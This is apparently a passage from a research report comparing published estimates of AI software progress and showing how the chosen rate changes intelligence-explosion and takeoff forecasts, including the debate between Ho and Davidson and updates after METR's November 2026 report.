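The coefficient c, the yearly gain in score among models whose base models have the same loss, was 6.9 points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The open-weight frontier as a whole rose by 13.3 points a year, so scores at fixed loss rose 52% as fast (interval 35% to 75%).

The equation explains 90% of the variation in scores, and the result was about the same for all three kinds of test text. Using models from only one developer changed the result more, but the 52% figure stayed within the error bars. The ratio combines two kinds of average, since c describes all 19 models and the frontier trend follows only the record-setters. Ivanov is unsure whether the ratio applies to the leading closed models. If it does, a cap on pretraining loss, such as the limits Pachocki has proposed, would at most halve the pace of progress.

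Ivanov's 6.9 points still don't measure progress at fixed compute. A better recipe that reaches the same loss with a third of the compute is software progress, but the equation doesn't count it because the loss hasn't changed. The 6.9 points also include gains from using more compute for reinforcement learning and longer answers. Converting the figure into a rate of software progress would require knowing how much compute each model used for pretraining, reinforcement learning and answering the benchmark questions.

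## Published rates compared, and their effect in a takeoff model

The table lists the main estimates from slowest to fastest. All but the first are about language models, and all but one are about training compute.

| Study | Period | Held fixed | Distilled models and post-training | Per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | Accuracy on images | Neither | 1.7× | 16 months |
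| Forethought, from Gundlach and colleagues' experiments | 2017–2025 | Compute (10¹⁸ FLOP) | Neither | 1.9× | 13 months |
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | Compute (10¹⁹ FLOP) | Neither | 1.9× | 13 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, training experiments | 2012–2023 | Loss, while the largest runs grew | Neither | 2.2× | 10 months |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2012–2023 | Loss or compute, equal by assumption | Pretraining only | 2.8× | 8 months |
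| Gundlach and colleagues, running costs | 2024–2025 | Score | Both | 3.2× | 7 months |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 2019–2025 | Compute | Both, in part | 3.5× | 6.6 months |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared progress | 2022–2025 | Compute | Distilled models, but no reasoning models | 3.5× | 6.6 months |
| Mertens and colleagues, record among major developers | 2023–2025 | Score | As above | 6× | 4.6 months |
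| Ho and colleagues, slopes from Llama | to 2025 | Compute | Post-training in part, no distilled models | 6× | 4.6 months |
| Ho and colleagues, direct estimate | to 2025 | Capability | As above | 10× | 3.6 months |
| Scher, median | 2023–2025 | Capability | Both | 16× | 3.0 months |
| Scher, weighted mean | 2023–2025 | Capability | Both | 57× | 2.1 months |
| Mertens and colleagues, record among all developers | 2023–2025 | Score | Distilled models, but no reasoning models | 63× | 2.0 months |

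The table leaves out price trends, which also reflect hardware costs and profit margins.

Takeoff equations use growth rates, so the number of doublings a year matters more than the yearly factor. For language models, the rates in the table range from 0.9 to 6 doublings a year.

### How much of the spread comes from the choice of measure

Estimates that share a data set best show the effect of the measure itself. In Mertens and colleagues' data, software efficiency doubled 1.8 times a year at fixed compute. The least compute that any model had used to reach a low score halved 2.6 times a year among major developers and 6 times a year among all developers. The rate for all developers is more than triple the fixed-compute rate, though much of the increase came from distillation, differences between companies and the growing number of models.

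In Ho and colleagues' data, the two measures gave almost the same rate. Their direct estimates were 10× a year at fixed capability and 11× at fixed compute, after conversion with their average slope. The difference is larger in Forethought's recalculation, where holding compute at 10¹⁸ FLOP instead of letting it grow gives about half as many doublings.

Other choices matter at least as much. Ho and colleagues' fixed-compute estimate ranges from 4× to 20× a year, or 2.0 to 4.3 doublings, depending only on which Llama generation the slope comes from. The small training experiments, which also hold compute fixed, give 0.9 doublings a year.

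The effects of scope and period are harder to separate. The slowest estimates for language models cover only pretraining. The faster ones mostly include some gains from later stages of training, but they also rely more on models from 2023 onwards, so either difference could explain their higher rates.

An annual rate of progress calculated from a short period can take almost any value. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Repeating that reduction every month for a year would cut the compute requirement by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million.

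### The rates modellers chose

In May 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, collected evidence on progress at fixed performance and at fixed compute to update the timelines in *AI 2027*, the group's scenario of rapid AI progress. Lifland found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance usually fell by 2.5× to 3.5× a year on text prediction and general-knowledge tests, and by more than 10× a year in mathematics and coding. To estimate progress at fixed compute, Lifland compared successive Qwen models. Performance improved over one seven-month gap by as much as almost 4× more compute would have improved it, but improved little over two three-month gaps. Lifland estimated the fixed-compute rate at about 4× a year, with high uncertainty.

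Lifland combined the evidence into an estimate of 4× a year, then raised the growth rate by a third, from 2 doublings a year to 2.67 (6.3× a year), because none of the evidence included methods whose advantage grows with scale. Lifland was very unsure about the size of this adjustment.

The adjustment suits a forecast in which training compute keeps growing. Lifland assumed growth of 4.5× a year until 2028, slowing to 1.55× by 2031. If the extra software gain is proportional to the growth of compute, it shrinks as that growth slows, and the rate of software progress falls from 6.3× to about 4.6×. In a takeoff with fixed compute, the rate would return to 4×. A model that kept 6.3× throughout would include gains from larger training runs that did not happen.

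In Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026, Ho put software progress higher, with a best guess of around 10× a year and an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, after including all training compute. Ho stressed that this was a judgement that might change from day to day.

Post-training accounts for at least some of the difference from earlier figures. Ho lists an informal Anthropic estimate, given without reasoning, of 3× a year for post-training. Multiplying that by the 2.8× for pretraining gives 8.4×, which is close to Ho's 10×, though Ho didn't derive the 10× this way.

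Ho also offers a reason to doubt a rate this high. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so 10× a year implies a nearly million-fold gain in efficiency. The two designs don't look different enough to explain that. In their experiments, Patel and Han found a gain of about 44× over a similar period. Post-training, distillation and scale dependence would have to account for the remaining factor of about 20,000.

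Some modellers use a published rate directly. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) starts from a doubling of training efficiency every 4.5 months, or 6.3× a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites growth of 6× a year in software and 4× a year in the compute used for the largest training runs. Together these would give 24× a year, but the paper uses 10× for effective compute and calls that conservative. If compute grows 4× a year, the 10× figure implies software progress of only 2.5× a year.

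*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* uses the growth of software efficiency in 2024 as an input. According to a commenter's summary of the model's sensitivity analysis, it is one of the inputs that could lengthen the time from full coding automation to superintelligence to more than 6.5 years.

### What a different rate does to the equations

In a takeoff model, a measured rate sets how fast software is improving when the takeoff begins, and it helps determine r, the returns to software R&D.

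The starting rate of software progress affects how long a takeoff lasts, even when the exponent stays the same. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, the growth rate of the software level, A, is proportional to A^0.39 once AI systems do all the research. Each doubling therefore takes 0.76 times as long as the one before, and the growth rate rises tenfold after about 8.5 doublings. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, this tenfold increase takes about 17 months. It would take 29 months with a starting rate of 3× a year, and 8 months with 60×.

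But the exponent would change too. With the same research input, r rises in proportion to the past growth rate of software. Moving from 3× to 10× a year multiplies r by

ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1,

and moving from 3× to 60× multiplies it by 3.7. Ho writes that replacing 3× with 10× should raise estimates of r several-fold, which overstates the effect somewhat.

Suppose a modeller used a software rate of 3× a year and got an r of 0.6, well below the threshold for accelerating progress. The next table shows how r changes when only the software rate changes.

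| Software rate | r | Powers of ten of effective compute a year | Years for six powers of ten | Time to repeat three years of software progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 0.6 | 1.13 | 5.3 | 11 years |
| 10× | 1.3 | 1.65 | 3.6 | 19 months |
| 60× | 2.2 | 2.43 | 2.5 | 5 months |

The third and fourth columns assume that training compute grows 4.5× a year. The last column shows how long AI researchers would need, in a takeoff with fixed chips, to repeat the software gains of the three years before automation. It assumes that research input grows in proportion to software efficiency, that λ = 1, and that automation brings no initial speed-up. Such a speed-up would shorten all three times by the same factor.

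The drop from 11 years to 19 months is so large because r rises above 1, which makes progress accelerate instead of slowing down. All three rows could be different measurements of the same history.

The substitution is valid only if the software rate and the research input cover the same years. Ho suspects that progress may have sped up with the recent growth of post-training, so 10× may be too high for earlier years. AI companies' research staff and compute budgets also grew quickly recently. If research input grew 1.5 times as fast as in the data behind the original estimate, r would rise by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2.1.

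Forecasts in powers of ten also depend on the rate. Redwood Research's median forecast is about six powers of ten of effective compute in the first year after automation. By the table, that equals 5.3 years of ordinary progress at 3× a year but 2.5 years at 60×. Ho gives about a 15% chance of five powers of ten of software progress in a year. Comparing the two forecasts requires knowing how much ordinary progress each forecaster thinks a power of ten represents.

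Davidson and Houlden estimate that software could improve by 6 to 16 powers of ten beyond the first AI system able to automate AI research. They convert this to 6 to 16 years' worth of progress, because effective compute has recently grown by about 10× a year. If software alone had improved 10× a year while compute grew 4.5×, effective compute would have grown 45× a year, and the same improvement would be only 3.6 to 9.7 years' worth.

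### Why part of the effect can cancel

The fourth column of the table assumes that the milestone stays six powers of ten away whatever the software rate. That is reasonable if the compute requirement is estimated independently of that rate. In 2020, for example, Ajeya Cotra estimated the training compute for human-level AI by comparison with the human brain, and forecast a median date of around 2050. Epoch AI's newsletter cites the writer Scott Alexander's argument that this was perhaps more than a decade too late because Cotra had underestimated software progress.

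Davidson's 2023 takeoff model also based its compute requirement on the brain, and with its original settings it predicted human-level AI in 2040. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, compute and software then grew faster than expected, and updating the two growth rates moves the median prediction to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

The AI Futures Model sets its requirement differently. One of its developers explains in the comments on the post that they first convert the past trend in time horizons from dates into effective compute, then extrapolate it to the horizon needed for full coding automation. A higher software rate means that effective compute grew faster in the past, so each lengthening of the time horizon corresponds to more effective compute, which raises the requirement.

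If compute and software keep growing at their past rates, the assumed rate of software progress doesn't change the predicted date of a milestone. A higher rate makes effective compute grow faster but also raises the amount needed to reach the milestone, and the two effects cancel exactly. Suppose the trend reaches the milestone in 3.6 years. The milestone is then 4.1 powers of ten of effective compute away for a modeller who assumes software improves 3× a year, 6 for one who assumes 10×, and 8.8 for one who assumes 60×.

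The three rates again lead to different dates if compute stops growing, because each implies that software contributed a different share of past progress. With no growth in compute and no change in the pace of software, reaching the milestone would take 8.6 years at 3× a year, 6 years at 10× and 5 years at 60×. With a fixed requirement of six powers of ten for all three rates, the times would be 12.6, 6 and 3.4 years. Fitting the requirement to history therefore reduces the ratio of the longest time to the shortest from 3.7 to 1.7.

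The feedback from better research taste partly cancels in the same way. In the AI Futures Model, taste alone accelerates progress if m, the doublings of taste per doubling of effective compute, is greater than β. The developers' median values are 0.248 for m and 0.315 for β, so each doubling of research speed from taste alone takes about 20% longer than the last. In 38% of their simulations, the doublings get shorter.

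Suppose, for illustration, that the median values correspond to a software rate of 3× a year, and a modeller replaces that rate with 10×. β falls by a factor of 2.1, to 0.15. If m stays at 0.248, it is now 65% above β. But the developers estimated m from how quickly AI systems moved through the human range of ability in the past. If effective compute was growing faster than they thought, each doubling brought less improvement, so m also falls, to 0.17, which is only 13% above β.

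*TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose experiments, provides newer data for this calculation. In its recent results, AI systems become twice as efficient at using experimental compute with every 4.6-point increase on the ECI. The researchers use this rate to revise two takeoff models, assuming that it carries over from their test tasks to frontier research.

To turn 4.6 points into a value for m, a modeller needs to know how many ECI points a doubling of effective compute adds. The slopes used earlier to split the ECI trend run from 6 to 15 points per tenfold increase in compute. At 6 points, m is 0.39 and software doubles 7.2 times a year, while at 15 points, m is 0.98 and software doubles 1.7 times a year. Multiplying m by the number of software doublings per year gives the yearly gain in taste from software alone, which is 2.8 doublings at 6 points and 1.6 at 15.

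Whether taste accelerates progress depends on this product, because β is past growth in research effort divided by past growth in software. The product equals the software gain in ECI points divided by 4.6. The condition therefore depends mainly on how many points software adds at fixed compute, which the data constrain fairly well, and much less on the compute factor, which they constrain poorly. The cancellation works only if a modeller estimates m and β with the same slope. Comparing the 0.39 or 0.98 with the AI Futures Model's β of 0.315 would mix two conversions.

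Nothing cancels when a model's feedback comes from running more workers in proportion to A, as in the last column of the table. If A doubles, the model doubles the workforce, whether or not the measured doubling allowed twice as many useful researchers to run.

Instead of using effective compute, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. With Kokotajlo's values, uplift was 2× in August 2026, full coding automation requires 20×, and uplift minus one doubles every five months. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings and leads to May 2028.

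That calculation doesn't use a rate of software progress, but the full model needs one to simulate what happens afterwards. Lifland and colleagues report that anchoring the model to time horizons, coding uplift or company revenue gives similar dates for full coding automation. This agreement is some reassurance about the date, but it is little evidence about r.

### Does scale dependence make r too high?

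Ho makes two criticisms of existing estimates of r, which would move r in opposite directions. One is that they often use a software rate of 3× a year, which Ho now considers too low. The other is that they credit research with gains that came from using a few scale-dependent methods in ever larger training runs, and those gains would stop in a takeoff with fixed compute.

Forethought's recalculation indicates roughly how large the second correction is. Halving the number of doublings would halve r, almost exactly cancelling the increase from replacing 3× with 10×. This close match is a coincidence, because 10¹⁸ FLOP is an arbitrary scale far below the frontier, but it shows why Ho finds the net effect unclear.

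Ho concludes that a software intelligence explosion is less likely than it seemed, though not ruled out. Automated researchers might find methods that work much better at the same compute, or a large number of small improvements. Ho thinks both are probably hard, since human researchers would otherwise have found them already. Ho is less sure about progress from better data, such as new practice tasks for reinforcement learning, which may depend less on scale. In the year before Ho wrote, capabilities improved without much growth in training compute, and Ho thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent methods do.

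In a November 2026 reply, Davidson accepts that scale dependence inflates r, but argues that the size of the error depends on how much compute grows between discovering a method and measuring its benefit. In one of Davidson's invented examples, mixture-of-experts gives a 1.1× gain in small runs and a 4× gain in runs of 10²⁵ FLOP. A company that discovers it early and measures it after a thousandfold increase in compute records the 4× gain. But Davidson guesses that companies measure progress every few months, over which compute grows much less, and that the error is therefore small.

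The interval between comparisons also matters for the company in Davidson's other example, which triples its training compute in a year. Its measured gain is 3.3×, compared with 2.5× at the old scale. In doublings, the measured gain is about 30% higher, and so is any r calculated from it. Suppose instead that methods and compute advance steadily and the company compares each quarter's methods with the previous quarter's. In each comparison, the new methods have only a quarter as much advantage from scale, and compute has had only a quarter of the time to grow, so the error over the year shrinks to about 7%.

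Davidson's argument is a good one about measurements inside companies, but Ho's criticism of the published estimates still holds. *Algorithmic progress in language models* fits a single trend to more than a decade of models, and Gundlach and colleagues compare modern Transformers with a design from before 2017. Neither re-estimates progress every few months against the latest methods. Davidson's argument would apply fully if companies published the measurements Davidson asks for.

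Frequent measurement also can't correct for discoveries that larger scales made possible or easier. Davidson and Houlden tried to correct for these with their factor of 9/16. A company could measure each method at the right scale and still overestimate what its researchers would have found with fixed compute.

Forethought describes improvements as coming in batches, each of which becomes available once training runs are large enough. With fixed compute, researchers would gradually use up the batches already available. This lowers the expected pace of a takeoff, but it also makes past data less reliable for predicting that pace. A takeoff that began when training runs had reached 10³² FLOP might have many methods available that don't help at 10²⁷ FLOP, so r could be higher than in any past data.

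Ho and Davidson therefore disagree partly about which comparison matters. Ho's objection is strong against long historical averages, but Davidson has a strong reply for recent comparisons inside companies. Neither has measured how many discoveries depended on compute growth.

### Updates after METR's report

METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic provides evidence that doesn't rely on the rates in the first table. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with 1.3× to 3× plausible, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had sped up progress by 1.7×.

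Less than three months earlier, even the AI Futures Model's most aggressive forecast put the chance of a 1.7× speed-up by November below 4%. Lifland and colleagues kept the model's parameter distributions but discarded simulations that didn't match the new estimate. The median date for an AI system as good at research as the best human researchers moved to February 2027. When they also required the simulations to match an estimated speed-up of 1.2× in May 2026, the predictions became slower, because this implied less rapid growth. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

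A measured speed-up is better evidence of how much AI contributes to research now than of how fast returns diminish, because a twofold speed-up could come before either an explosion or a slowdown.

Davidson draws this distinction in an assessment of the report. Davidson now expects full automation of AI research much sooner, but made only a moderate update towards an intelligence explosion afterwards. The assessment splits the feedback loop into three links:

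- Higher capability leads to more research labour. Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than before, because a moderate rise in ECI brought a big increase in labour.
- More labour leads to more total research effort. Progress roughly doubled in speed although compute growth had not accelerated, which rules out the strictest views of compute as a bottleneck. Compute could still become a bottleneck later.
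- More research effort leads to higher capability. This is the link that r describes, and Davidson thinks it is only a little stronger than before.

Ho's objection could still apply to the last two links. Davidson acknowledges that progress might be much slower if companies couldn't increase training compute and so missed methods that only appear at new scales. METR's statement that it saw no foreseeable bottlenecks is some evidence against this. But Anthropic's training compute was still growing during the period METR studied, so METR couldn't test what happens when that growth stops. Davidson considers an intelligence explosion far from inevitable and expects automation to make progress two to three times faster even without one.
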